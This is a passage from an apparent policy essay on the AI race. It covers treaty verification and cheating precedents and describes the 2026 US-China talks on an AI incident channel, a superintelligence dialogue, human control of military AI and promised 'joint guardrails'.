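The scores are invented, and a government that thought extinction worse than second place would give up the race sooner. The calculation depends on leaders' beliefs, which can change quickly. People outside the AI industry often accept that machines much cleverer than humans would be dangerous, and doubt only that anyone will build them soon. A serious accident or a wave of unemployment might end that doubt. American voters could also reverse the decision to race at an election, so that decision is a poor reason to tell them that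 campaigning is pointless.

Cheating is a harder problem. Critics fear that an AI treaty would restrain careful companies while authoritarian states kept developing AI. The Soviet Union joined a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them until the early 1990s. That convention had no inspections, so its failure is a better argument for verification than against treaties. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty did not prevent the test, but 21 years is a long time in AI. Governments could use such a delay to prepare if they could detect violations and could still restrain AI.

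### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They signed nothing on AI at the first meeting, in Beijing in May (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this their first AI dialogue, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive. Days later the presidents agreed in Washington on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

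On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and to try to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a public hug and a Chinese promise of more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough.

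Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The understanding on military decisions would not limit how capable a model may become.

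Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a real change from September. He gave no details, and when NBC asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to exclude both Belfield's agency and the MIRI treaty.

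A warning channel can still be useful. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But by then they had been negotiating about tests for five years, with draft texts and rival inspection plans. The United States and China have not published any drafts. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they agree on a text there, it will matter whether Trump submits it to Congress, because guardrails that depend on the two presidents' friendship may not last after either leaves office.
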